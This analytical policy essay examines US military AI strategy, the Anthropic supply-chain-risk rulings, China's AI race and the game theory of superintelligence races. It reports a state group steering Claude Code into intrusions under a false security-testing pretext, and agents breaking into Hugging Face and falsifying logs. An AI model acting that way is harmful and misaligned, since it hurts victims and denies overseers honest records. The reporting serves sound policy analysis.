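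The final rulings also reached opposite results. On 27 August Lin set aside the designation under the first law, which applies only when an adversary might sabotage or subvert a system. She found that openly enforcing contract terms was not sabotage, and that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. She called the government's record for its actions "slim" in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026).

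On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation 2–1. The second law covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the department could reasonably fear further manipulation. The majority accepted that the company might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

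By then, the government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could interfere with the government version of Claude after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The majority thought it was enough that the company trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also cited Claude's past refusals of government requests, although Anthropic had later fixed these.

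Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not a supply chain risk under this law, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*. The majority's reading seems very broad. Every large AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so the department could apply the same reasoning to any of them.

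The rulings do not contradict each other, because the two laws define the risk differently. Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough to choose targets.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, reported that the government opposed this on 18 November, arguing that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thought a rehearing was likely because the full court had overturned decisions in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by late November, so the ban on Claude in department work remained in force.

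Emil Michael told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk. He complained that its terms prohibited battlefield management and weapons development, much wider restrictions than the two the company says it kept. If Michael was right, the department had a stronger practical case, because Agent Network is a battle management project.

### The case for certification before a contract

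Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, reached a conclusion similar to Amodei's about reliability in its April 2026 report *Hands on the Trigger*. The report accepts much of the department's case for speed. AI can search more drone footage than any team of analysts and can give commanders a clearer picture sooner. An autonomous drone can also keep operating when an enemy jams its link to the operator, which ARI considers the strongest argument for autonomy. But nobody can call back a drone that has lost its link, so ARI argues that autonomy is often most useful in the conditions where its mistakes are hardest to stop.

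Older automatic weapons such as Aegis follow rules that engineers wrote and can trace after an accident. Machine-learning systems learn their rules from data, and can fail without warning when conditions change. ARI gives the example of Maven, the Pentagon's system for finding objects in drone and satellite images. Its developers had trained it mainly on images from the Middle East and Afghanistan, and it worked so poorly over Ukraine in 2022 that they had to add images from there. An enemy can also cause such errors deliberately. Researchers have put tape on a stop sign and made image-recognition software mistake it for a speed limit sign.

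A human supervisor may not catch these mistakes. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the crew of an American Patriot battery had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire, and shot down a British Tornado jet. The army then kept launchers on standby so that firing would require a deliberate human step. Days later an officer ordered launchers made ready, intending only to prepare, but the system automatically fired at an American navy jet and killed its pilot.

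ARI proposes that Congress require that a person have at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and urgent defences, such as a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles, would be exempt. The proposal fits the speed argument well because it allows full autonomy where seconds matter and makes officials justify it elsewhere.

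Five seconds is probably too short to achieve much, though. Part of the evidence comes from a laboratory study of how long drivers need to understand a traffic scene, and judging whether a truck carries soldiers or refugees may be harder. ARI itself says that with ten seconds or less, the difference between automatic and manual operation is meaningless. It presents the rule as a minimum that would also need training and better screens.

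Its other proposal is to certify AI systems before the Pentagon awards a contract. A supplier would have to meet standards for privacy, robustness, human oversight, verification and explainability, and record the results on a "model card". The card would also describe the training data and its gaps, the conditions the system was tested in, its known failures, and the uses it is unsuitable for. Officers might have learned from a card for the early version of Maven not to rely on it in Europe. ARI wants this check before the contract because the supplier has already made most of the choices that determine whether people can oversee the system by then, and because programmes become harder to change once the military depends on them.

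Certification would conflict with Hegseth's 30-day rule for new models. If every update needed a new certificate, the department would either miss the deadline or rush the tests. Without recertification, the card would soon describe a model no longer in use. A strict standard for explainability could also exclude all of today's most advanced models, because their developers often cannot explain a particular output. Certifying each model for particular uses would avoid much of the problem. The department could give staff a new model for summarising documents within 30 days, and keep the old one for recommending targets until the new one had passed its tests.

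## Whether the documents' claims about rivals have held up

All five documents make claims about what America's rivals can do and what they want. Events since 2021 provide early evidence about four of these claims: that China could overtake the United States in AI, that it is racing to build AGI, that adversaries will attack with AI faster than people can respond, and that rivals' promises are worthless.

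### How close China has come

The 2021 warning that China could take the lead in AI within a decade could still prove correct, because the decade ends in 2031. More than halfway through that period, China is close behind the United States but has not overtaken it.

The research institute Epoch AI compares open-weight models with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer. Its index combines a model's scores on many tests. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the best open models were about three months behind in October 2025 and four months behind in May 2026. The gap on the index grew from about 7 points to 8. The gap in cyber skills was wider, at six to seven months in October 2026.

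These figures are only a rough guide to the gap between the two countries. Many of the leading open models are Chinese, including the best of them on cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai. But some Chinese companies keep their best models closed, and an American company could release a strong open one. Epoch also compared the countries directly in January 2026 and found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by less than four.

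The true gap may be larger than public test scores indicate, because developers can train a model on similar questions, and open models have tended to do worse on private tests. Nobody outside the companies can test models that they have not released.

A steady lag of several months means China is not overtaking the United States, but it gives the American military little protection. If Chinese developers match an American model after seven months, the Chinese army takes another year to put it to use, and the Pentagon takes two years to adopt the original, Chinese soldiers would have the capability five months before American ones. This supports Secretary Hegseth's emphasis on quick adoption more than heavy spending to widen the lead. It is much harder to find out how fast the Chinese military adopts AI than how good Chinese models are.

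China is further behind in chips. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November 2026 that it was "probably many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. His administration sells China the H200 chip, so he has a reason to play down what Chinese companies could do with it. He also said Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because China was trying to develop its own chips. That could mean the Chinese chips are already good enough for many purposes, or that Beijing is accepting worse computers now to be independent later.

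The United States also has far more computing power than China. Pilz and colleagues' *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the United States had about 75% of the performance in its worldwide dataset and China 15%, though the dataset covered only a minority of AI supercomputers. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that by the end of 2027 China would rent nearly a third of its advanced computing power from data centres abroad and get another 7% from smuggled chips, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*. The Commerce Department issued rules against remote access to restricted chips in November 2026. If it enforces them well, China will find it harder to overtake the United States, though DeepSeek has already shown that a Chinese company can do a lot with limited computing power.

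### What China wants from AI

Jacob Helberg claimed in 2024 that China was racing towards AGI, but his own commission's report contained no support for this. Other sources offer better evidence, but it is mixed. Whether the claim is true also depends on whether "racing" means a government crash programme, a company's ambition or a general wish to lead in AI.

American officials most often cite the 2017 AI development plan from China's State Council, which aimed to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, with an AI industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Garrison Lovely, writing in Obsolete, converted this to about $190 billion. A 2024 commercial forecast expected the Chinese market to reach $155 billion by 2030 and the American market $224 billion. Lovely concluded that the target suggested normal industrial growth. The plan predates ChatGPT by several years, so it is weak evidence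 of what Chinese leaders think about AGI now.

More suggestive evidence comes from April 2023, when the Politburo, the Communist Party's top policy body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*. The city of Beijing published measures to promote it a month later. The Chinese phrase can mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), but it can also mean general-purpose AI, such as an ordinary chatbot. An American reader may therefore see either a race to AGI or ordinary industrial policy, depending on the translation.

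China's "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 is mostly about getting people to use AI. The State Council wanted adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030, across industry, research, health care, public administration and daily life. None of the policy's targets is AGI. A government that believed the first AGI would decide the balance of power would probably not measure its progress by adoption, though China could also be pursuing AGI without announcing it.

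Chinese companies are much more open about their ambitions. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AGI. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the same of his company in February 2025, when it announced it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $53 billion) on cloud computing and AI over three years. That September he called AGI a certainty and said the ultimate goal was a superintelligence that improves itself.

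Researchers at Georgetown's CSET have made the most serious case that the Chinese state is also involved. A government-backed institute in Beijing has had AGI in its name since 2020. *Wuhan's AI Development* (2025), by Hannas and colleagues, describes how officials and state-backed institutes are spreading "embodied" AI, which learns from acting in the physical world, through the city's industry and administration. The researchers think embodied AI could offer a route to AGI that does not depend on ever larger language models. If they are right, Americans who compare only chatbots and data centres could miss a Chinese breakthrough. But there is no public sign that this research has produced anything as capable as the leading language models, and a long-term research programme does not by itself show that China is racing to build AGI.

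The Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025) that there was little evidence of a Chinese race for AGI or superintelligence, and worried that Americans could bring one about by continuing to describe it. Steve Hsu, a physicist who had long praised Chinese science, reported something similar after meeting investors, researchers and officials in Shanghai and Beijing in 2024. According to Gwern's summary of his account, nobody in China wanted to spend a billion dollars on one training run without clear orders from the top, and people there were quietly confident that China could catch up a few years after any American breakthrough.

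Hsu's point about spending no longer holds up well given Alibaba's plans, although Amazon alone expected to spend about $100 billion in 2025, nearly twice what Alibaba had budgeted for three years. He was right about catching up, except that it has taken Chinese developers months rather than years. The public evidence now supports the claim that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI. It doesn't show that the government is racing to build it first, and the government has less reason to race if following is this quick and cheap.

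### Attacks run by AI

The best-known test of the speed argument so far is an espionage campaign that Anthropic discovered in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group it named GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. It broke into a small number of them.

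The hackers chose the targets and built a system that divided each attack into small tasks. They told Claude it was running legitimate tests for a security company. Claude explored the targets' networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data it found by its intelligence value. People approved the important steps, such as the move from scouting to breaking in and the choice of what to steal. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people made perhaps four to six critical decisions in each campaign.

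Some security researchers doubted this. Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had published none of the technical traces, such as internet addresses, that would let other defenders check their own networks. Dan Tentler, who runs a security company, did not believe that attackers could get so much out of a model that gave everyone else refusals and mistakes. China's foreign ministry objected to accusations without evidence. Anthropic sells AI for cyber defence, so it had some commercial interest in a frightening story, although this one reflected badly on its own product.

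Anthropic's report partly supports the doubters. Claude's output included passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the hackers had to check its results. The figure of 80 to 90% also measures the amount of work Claude did, not its importance. Hackers could automate most of the labour and still choose the targets and decide what to take.

The hacking campaign that used Claude only partly supports the speed argument. Anthropic first wrote that Claude had made thousands of requests per second, then corrected this to thousands of requests, "often multiple per second". This is still much faster than a team of people could type. But Anthropic spent about ten days investigating, while it banned accounts and warned the victims. Automated defences might have protected some victims sooner, but a bigger American lead would not have, because the hackers were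 using an American model. The most direct defence would have been better checks on Anthropic's customers, since the hackers had to get past those checks to use Claude.

Two other state-linked cases were more modest, with AI doing part of the hackers' work. In July 2025 Ukrainian officials found malware, probably from Russian military intelligence, that used a Chinese open model to write its commands as it ran. Google reported in February 2026 that a Chinese group had used its Gemini model to analyse vulnerabilities and plan tests against American targets. Bessent went further in November, saying that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models and that the best defence was for American laboratories to keep their lead, but he did not describe an attack.

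His worry about the models themselves is reasonable. When a software company fixes a security flaw, the fix is sometimes public before users receive it, and an attacker can study it to find the flaw. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes in the Firefox browser into working attacks for about $1,000 each, and that the victim would only have to click once. This gives defenders less time, as the 2021 commissioners predicted. But the most obvious remedy is to send out updates sooner, which does not require a more powerful AI than China's.

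The closest event to the large, autonomous attack that the commissioners imagined was an American accident. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide it by falsifying logs, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. Machines can attack in large numbers without orders, but so far the public evidence for this comes from a developer's failure to control its own agents, not from an enemy.

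Drone attacks have become very large without much AI. On one night in September 2025, Russia launched about 800 drones and decoys at Ukraine, most of which flew towards coordinates that people had entered in advance. Ukraine stopped most of them with guns, jamming, missiles and cheap interceptor drones, many of which had human pilots. The commissioners were right about the numbers, but the drones took hours to arrive and did not coordinate like the swarms in the commissioners' report, so a country without autonomous defences could still resist them. A faster swarm that adapted during the attack would be harder to stop.

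### What China has agreed to

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence's 2021 Final Report said Chinese promises to limit autonomous weapons would probably be empty. Since the Biden-Xi statement on nuclear weapons, the United States and China have set up regular talks on AI, which began as part of their trade negotiations.

Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 that their governments should discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The first session took place in September during the eighth round of trade consultations, according to a commerce ministry announcement carried in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng led the session. Both are economic officials, which may help explain why the published results concern incidents and general risks but not weapons.

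Later that month, after Xi's state visit to Washington, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. The American version, in AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026), and the Chinese version, in Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), agree on the main points. The two sides differ more on global rules and on what the two presidents settled in Shenzhen on 19 November. On global rules, Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) quotes a Chinese spokesman who wanted the United Nations to be the main channel.

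| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Next round | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Global rules | Trump opposes "any form of globalist regulation" | The United Nations should be the main channel |
| Human control, after Shenzhen | AI should not act autonomously in major military actions | AI should always remain under human control |

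The agreement in the last row might have set a real limit on weapons. But the official Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), does not mention military AI, and VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included the agreement. For now, the evidence for it is what Bessent told a television interviewer.

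In the same interview, Bessent said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, which is a much broader rule than one about major actions. The broader rule would forbid a ship's gun from firing automatically at a missile, while the narrower one would allow that and perhaps also a swarm that chose its own targets in a small battle. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that the Chinese military wants to use AI to make decisions faster than its opponents. He thought commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless the two sides defined which decisions people must make.

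The incident channel is more promising because it requires something specific. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that it would likely be used if an AI agent gained unauthorised access to systems in the other country. Each government would first have to require its own companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be to use the channel. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental AI cyber attack that shuts down a hospital. If one happened and Beijing called Washington within hours, American officials would have some evidence that China keeps such promises. If China said nothing and investigators later traced the attack there, that would be evidence that it does not.

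There has been some follow-up, though slowly. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to share ways of testing advanced models before release, according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, from the Taiwanese news site UDN, gave 27 November as the date of the next round. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), the commentator Gilad Abiri proposed that the next round cover what developers must do before they release a system. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September results might already be close to the most the two countries could manage, because China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up.

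An older agreement gives better evidence of whether China keeps its promises. In September 2015, Presidents Xi and Obama agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its own companies. The security company FireEye found that Chinese break-ins had fallen sharply by 2016, although the decline had started before the agreement. The agreement may have helped for a while, but by late 2018 American officials were saying that China was violating it.

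China has recently been more reliable on trade. On 24 November 2026 it extended its suspension of export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, metals that chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, even though its commerce ministry said the new American chip rules broke an understanding between the presidents. American companies would notice at once if the shipments stopped, and China gets something in return for continuing them. An agreement on autonomous weapons would have neither advantage unless inspectors could check the software. The commissioners' doubts about the kind of treaty they were discussing are therefore still reasonable, but "empty" is too sweeping a description of Chinese commitments in general. The AI dialogue is not yet evidence either way, because it sets no limit on AI that China could break.

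### The missile gap

Critics of the AI race often compare it to the "missile gap". After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, many Americans feared that it would soon have far more long-range nuclear missiles than the United States. In August 1958, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets could have 100 in 1960 and 500 by 1961 or 1962. Obsolete recounts that the Soviets turned out to have four when the United States had dozens.

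The error lasted about four years, for several reasons. The estimates described what Soviet factories could produce, which analysts and politicians easily confused with actual production. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the confusion by boasting in 1959 that a single factory had made 250 rockets in a year. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, gave higher estimates than the other services. American U-2 spy planes found no sign of a large force, but they had photographed only part of the country, and President Eisenhower would not reveal the flights to defend himself against critics. John F. Kennedy made the gap an issue in his winning 1960 presidential campaign.

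By September 1961, satellite photographs had led US intelligence agencies to reduce their estimate to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers, which was still too high. Kennedy's administration knew by then that the United States had more missiles, but it went on to build 1,000 Minuteman missiles. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defence secretary, said in 1967 that the country would not have needed such a large arsenal with better information about Soviet plans. By that time the Soviet Union was also building missiles quickly.

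The AI documents resemble this case in some ways. Kuiken's advice to assume that China could surprise the United States at any time treats a possible capability much as the analysts of 1958 did. Companies that sell AI to the government have interests like the Air Force's, and some of the evidence is again secret.

However, the fear of China's AI capabilities rests on much firmer evidence than the fear of Soviet missiles did. The Soviet missile force hardly existed, whereas Chinese AI is good. Americans could not test Soviet missiles, but anyone can download a Chinese model such as GLM-5.3 and test it. The people who warned of a missile gap also claimed that the Soviet Union was pulling ahead, while most of the AI documents say that the United States leads and might lose its lead.

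The comparison fits better for claims about Chinese intentions and secret programmes, but it may be too optimistic about how quickly a mistake would be discovered. A satellite could show that a field in Kazakhstan had no launchers. Satellites can also find large data centres, but their photographs do not show whether the computers inside are answering customers' questions or training a secret model. If Americans are wrong about a Chinese race to AGI, they could take much longer than four years to find out.

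## What the documents share, and whether autonomous AI follows from the threat

The table below compares only the published texts of the five documents, so the classified annexes could change some of the entries on evidence.

| Document | Threat named | Evidence cited | Capability demanded | Alternatives considered | Limits accepted | Cost of its own AI failing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final Report, 2021 | Attacks at machine speed; China taking the lead in AI | Malware figures, Russian and Chinese weapons, current trends in AI | AI across the military, including some autonomous weapons | A global ban, rejected; ordinary defences against disinformation and data theft, accepted | Only people may authorise nuclear use; a person authorises the use of autonomous weapons | Warning about accidental escalation, no estimate |
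| National Security Memorandum, 2024 | Losing the lead to unnamed competitors, partly through theft | Past theft of American science | Advanced AI, adopted quickly | None to keeping the lead, though agencies had to compare AI with other tools for high-impact uses | Nine prohibited uses, until June 2026 | List of dangers to test for, no estimate |
| Report to Congress, 2024 | China reaching AGI first | None for a Chinese race to AGI | AGI | None compared with the project, though the commissioners also wanted export controls | None | Not mentioned |
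| AI Action Plan, 2025 | Rivals racing for dominance and using American technology | China's growing electricity grid | Dominance of AI in general; automated military tasks | International rules, dismissed briefly | Tests of frontier models; screening of DNA orders | Admission that AI is hard to predict, no estimate |
| Pentagon AI Strategy, 2026 | Unnamed adversaries in an arms race | None | The newest models within 30 days, AI agents, new ways of fighting with AI | None | The law | Judged smaller than the risk of delay, no estimate |

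The documents all begin with a capability that a rival has or may soon have, and mostly treat it as fixed whatever the United States does. They describe the harm of falling behind in more detail than any harm the US programme might cause. None of them estimates how likely American AI is to fail or how much damage a failure would do, although the decision to build it should depend on both.

How much a document asks for also has little to do with how strong its evidence is. The 2021 commissioners described particular attacks, whereas the U.S.-China commissioners asked for the most powerful technology without showing that China was racing to build it. In NSCAI's *Chair and Vice Chair Letter*, Eric Schmidt and Robert Work had defended acting on little knowledge, citing Henry Kissinger's observation that leaders have the most room to act when they know the least. This is often true of a new technology,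 but a government that knows little about Chinese AI may also know little about how its own AI will behave, which is a reason to test it.

The documents differ most on what machines may do by themselves. President Biden treated autonomy as a danger to test for, while Secretary Hegseth ordered AI agents for battle management. Even if every claim about China were true, that would not settle which position to take.

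### From needing AI to needing autonomous AI

Even if the threat is as serious as the documents describe, and the country needs AI to meet it, it needs autonomous AI only where waiting for a person to decide would make the defence fail. A missile about to hit a ship is the clearest case, and a drone that has lost its radio link may be another.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes an attack on the power grid that could be a third. Hackers could make digital thermostats switch on and off every few minutes, causing surges that burn out transformers, which can take years to replace. Software that disconnected the thermostats automatically could act during the first surge, and a false alarm would only leave some homes cold for an hour. The software might not need to be very advanced, since even a fuse cuts power without human approval.

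Most defence work allows more time, so people can use the most advanced AI available and still check its conclusions.

Keeping an officer involved is only useful if she has a real chance to say no. Hendrycks and colleagues worry that under time pressure her role could shrink to clicking "accept, accept, accept". They suggest that human approval of every minor engagement may matter less than explicit approval of severe or escalatory attacks. This seems a sensible way to use an officer's limited attention, but she may not know which engagements will escalate. For example, shooting down what appears to be a drone near a disputed island may look minor, but it could escalate the conflict if the aircraft has a pilot.

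Besides the accidental escalation in their war games, RAND's researchers thought each side could have strong incentives to use its autonomous systems "early and extensively" in a long crisis, according to Security Management's *Council Urges American Investment in AI for Security, Competition, and Regulation*. They thought this might make striking first more tempting. A war game cannot show how often this would happen in reality.

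A military can also create its own time pressure. Suppose an AI system starts finding targets in seconds, while a lawyer still takes 20 minutes to review each one. Someone will propose automating the lawyer's job because it now looks like the bottleneck, even though the enemy is no faster than before. Hendrycks and colleagues describe losing control in this way, through "a series of small, apparently sensible decisions", each of which saves time or money. So when an officer says there is no time for human review, the pressure may come from the military's own software rather than from the enemy.

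The Department of War strategy goes further than the speed argument justifies. Hegseth ordered a review of the funding for exercises and experiments that "do not meaningfully incorporate AI and autonomous capabilities". An officer planning to practise evacuating a field hospital would have a reason to add self-driving ambulances even if ordinary ones worked better. Units do have to try autonomy to find out where it helps, and an exercise is a fairly safe place to try it. But they would learn more by running the same exercise with and without autonomous systems than by including them every time.

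The first-to-AGI argument, by contrast, leads quite directly to autonomous AI. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that much of the military value of superintelligence would come from its ability to act autonomously. If a person had to check every step, the system could work only as fast as that person could read. A government that wanted the full advantage would have to give up much of that checking, and so accept a greater risk of losing control.

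### From needing a defence to needing the lead

Being ahead in technology does not guarantee a defence. The United States had some of the world's best engineers when it began the Strategic Defense Initiative in the 1980s, but it could not build a shield that would stop every Soviet missile, because attacking was easier than defending.

Hendrycks and colleagues think attackers have a similar advantage against critical infrastructure. A water plant may run for years with a known security flaw because it cannot shut down to install the fix, the software's maker has gone bankrupt, or other equipment works only with the old version. Even if the world's best AI could find the flaw and write the fix, the plant would still have to replace the equipment. Programs that receive frequent updates, such as the Chrome browser, are easier to defend, so a lead in AI might help more in defending them.

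Biological attacks raise the same problem, since a pathogen can spread faster than scientists can develop a cure. The paper recommends making infrastructure more resilient and stockpiling protective equipment. Like the screening of DNA orders, these defences work whichever country's AI the attacker used.

A country can also invent a weapon first and still lose its advantage. Britain introduced the tank in the First World War, but Germany made better use of tanks at the start of the Second. *Superintelligence Strategy* uses this history to argue that armed forces must integrate AI into their operations.

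The lead would be essential if being first brought an advantage that nobody else could overcome. Katzke and Futerman set out two conditions for this:

- AI would have to improve military power so suddenly that other states had no time to catch up.
- It would have to undermine their nuclear deterrents, because a country that can still retaliate with nuclear weapons is not at the winner's mercy.

An AI system might, for example, find every missile submarine or design an effective missile shield. Someone would still have to build and test the shield's interceptors, and rivals might see them doing so. A cyberweapon that destroyed a country's infrastructure could be ready much sooner, since it needs no factory, but it would not necessarily stop nuclear retaliation.

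*The Manhattan Trap* separates this kind of race from the more common American aim of keeping a general technological advantage. A government can support its chip industry and give its soldiers better software without trying to be the first to build superintelligence. Showing that a race to superintelligence is reckless would refute the U.S.-China commission's proposal and President Trump's later claim that whoever wins "super intelligence" wins, but not most of the five documents, which make the weaker case for a general advantage.

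### Why racing might defeat its own purpose

Katzke and Futerman assume, for the sake of argument, that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that governments act rationally, care most about their survival and understand what is at stake. They then ask what would happen if the United States acted on these assumptions.

Chinese leaders would have the same beliefs. If American superintelligence could remove China's ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons, they would see its development as a threat to their country's existence. They could wait until they were defenceless, or attack the data centres and chip factories first. Attacking the United States would be extremely dangerous too, but they might think that a cyber attack or a limited conventional strike would not provoke nuclear retaliation.

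The paper considers three ways a race might avoid this danger. China might not understand the importance of superintelligence, but then the United States would have no race to win. The United States might hide its progress, but the project's enormous data centres and electricity use would be hard to conceal, and spies might reveal the rest. Or China might hold back because it expected to win, but only if the race were very close, which would leave nobody time to make the technology safe.

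Better security would not solve the problem either. The United States would lose its lead if Chinese spies stole the research, but China would have more reason to attack if they couldn't.

If the Americans finish the system anyway, they could lose control of it. That would be catastrophic, because a system able to defeat every army could defeat its owner's too. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, but they argue that the assumptions behind the race make it more likely. A decisive advantage requires very rapid progress, which would leave safety researchers little time to keep up.

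Even a perfectly obedient system would give the few people in charge of it enormous power over other Americans. A race meant to protect democracy from China could therefore make a coup in the United States easier. Kuiken answered the question of control by saying that he prefers American democracy to the Chinese government, but this does not address the danger.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a race would be dangerous even if no one finished it, because it would worsen existing tensions and make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into war. American AI depends heavily on Taiwanese chips, so such a war could also destroy the lead the race was supposed to protect.

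*The Manhattan Trap* makes a strong argument against anyone who accepts both assumptions, but three replies seem important. First, the two governments may not be equally convinced. Chinese companies could build superintelligence for profit while Chinese officials still doubted its military value. An American official would then have a reason to hurry but no reason to expect an attack. However, a Manhattan Project might remove those doubts by clearly showing Beijing what Washington thought was at stake.

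The second reply is that a race is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides will build. Katzke and Futerman answer that it is a trust dilemma, another name for the assurance game, so enough confidence in each other would let both hold back. As they describe it, each state gets 10 if both refrain and 1 if both race, while a state that races alone gets 2 and its rival gets 0. (Read in the usual order, their printed table has the 2 and the 0 the wrong way round, which would make refraining best in every case.)

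Let *q* be the chance that the rival refrains. Refraining is worth 10*q* and racing is worth 2*q* + (1 − *q*), or *q* + 1, so refraining is better when *q* is above one ninth. With these payoffs, inspections could be quite unreliable and still give each side enough confidence to refrain. However, the authors invented the numbers, and if the reward for racing alone were larger, each side would need more trust in the other.

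The third reply is that nobody could verify compliance with an agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium for this reason, and because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger a halt. *The Manhattan Trap* responds that inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from ordinary AI by its huge data centres, and that civilian life would not yet depend on it. This response is the weakest part of the paper, because leading companies now develop their most powerful models partly to sell them, so the same data centre may both serve customers and train the next model. The paper also admits that more efficient methods, or training spread over many sites, would make control harder.

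Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that countries could move towards an agreed moratorium on superintelligence out of self-interest.

### Keeping the peace through sabotage

When Schmidt presented the 2021 report as the commission's chairman, he said, "to win in AI, we need more money, more talent, stronger leadership", as VentureBeat reported. Four years later, *Superintelligence Strategy*, which he wrote with Dan Hendrycks and Alexandr Wang, warned against trying to win completely.

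Hendrycks and colleagues still want the United States to compete. They recommend making more AI chips at home, building drones without relying on Chinese parts and using AI in military command. But they think an attempt to monopolise superintelligence would provoke sabotage, and they call the resulting standoff *mutual assured AI malfunction*, or MAIM. The name comes from mutual assured destruction, in which nuclear powers hold back because each can destroy the other even after being attacked.

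A government worried about a rival's AI project would start with spying. It could then corrupt the training data, make chips fail more often, or attack the data centre's power and cooling. If that failed, it might bomb the data centre. Both countries would know this, so neither would seek complete dominance.

The authors doubt that a country could protect such a project, and they criticise the U.S.-China commission's proposal for this reason. Building the data centre underground could take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees would still be a danger, and the construction would be visible to satellites. The authors also note that many of the best researchers for the project would be Chinese citizens.

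To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear which actions would lead to which responses, and to build data centres far from cities. They also want inspections, so that nobody attacks a data centre that is only running chatbots. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report whether a company is following the rules without revealing its secrets.

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* cites a reply by David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who proposed changes that MAIM would need to meet the conditions for deterrence. One problem is knowing when to act, because AI improves gradually and partly in secret, whereas a nuclear launch is a single event that other countries can usually detect. A government may attack an ordinary company if it acts early, or be too late if it waits. It may also not know whether the sabotage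 worked, since the developer could keep a copy of the model elsewhere.

Another problem is that an attack on a data centre might start a war. *The Manhattan Trap* predicts much the same reaction from Beijing as Schmidt and his co-authors do, but treats it as a reason to fear a race. Schmidt and his co-authors hope that governments will foresee the reaction and hold back. That requires both sides to understand and believe the threat, and Trump's public promises to win give little sign that fear of sabotage restrains him.

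A government that can disable a rival's AGI project can avoid coming second without building its own. Sabotage is risky, particularly if it involves missiles, but anyone who claims that the United States must build AGI first needs to explain why sabotage would fail or be worse than racing.

### When building is the best choice

A simple example shows how much the choice depends on the chance of a disaster. Its payoffs are invented, so it illustrates the choice but does not predict what any country will do.

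A state's payoff is 0 if neither side builds a powerful AI system, 10 if only it builds one, −10 if only its rival does, and −2 if both do. Each system also brings a probability *p* of a disaster that lowers both sides' payoffs by 100. For simplicity, the two risks are added together.

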